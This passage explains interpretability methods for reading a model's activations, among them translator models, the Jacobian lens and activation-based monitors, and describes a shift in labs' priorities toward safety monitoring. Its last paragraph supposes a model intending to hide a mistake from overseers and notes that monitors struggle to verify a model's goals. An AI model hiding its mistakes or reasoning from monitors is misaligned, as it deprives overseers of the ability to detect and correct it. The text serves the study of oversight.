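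The theorem about flexible mappings is a reason for caution here, because a capable translator may supply some of the content itself. As with the sentences decoded from brain scans, fluency is no evidence against this. A better test would be to ask the translator about something it could not guess from the topic, then change the activations and see whether its answer and the original model's behaviour both change accordingly.

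The Jacobian lens is more restricted and lists words instead of writing sentences. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each activation changed slightly. If raising an activation by 0.1 raises the score for "war" by 0.3, the entry is 3. The lens averages such tables over many places in many texts to read out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that gives little weight to groups of activations that produce poor readings. In their tests, it more reliably found the intermediate concepts that a model used in its reasoning. It still uses a single linear mapping for each layer, so it is much less able to produce invented content than a language model is.

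Laboratories increasingly need to read activations for practical purposes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain fully how models work, but now focuses more on research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Another is that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a similar shift at Google DeepMind.

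Lindsey argues that as models do more reasoning without writing it out, it becomes more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect their activations directly. A monitor's descriptions can be useful even if they are rough, just as "steak" is a useful label for the dog's signal. But to warn that a model intends to hide a mistake, a monitor has to identify the model's goal correctly, and researchers have no independent record of the model's goals to check the warning against.
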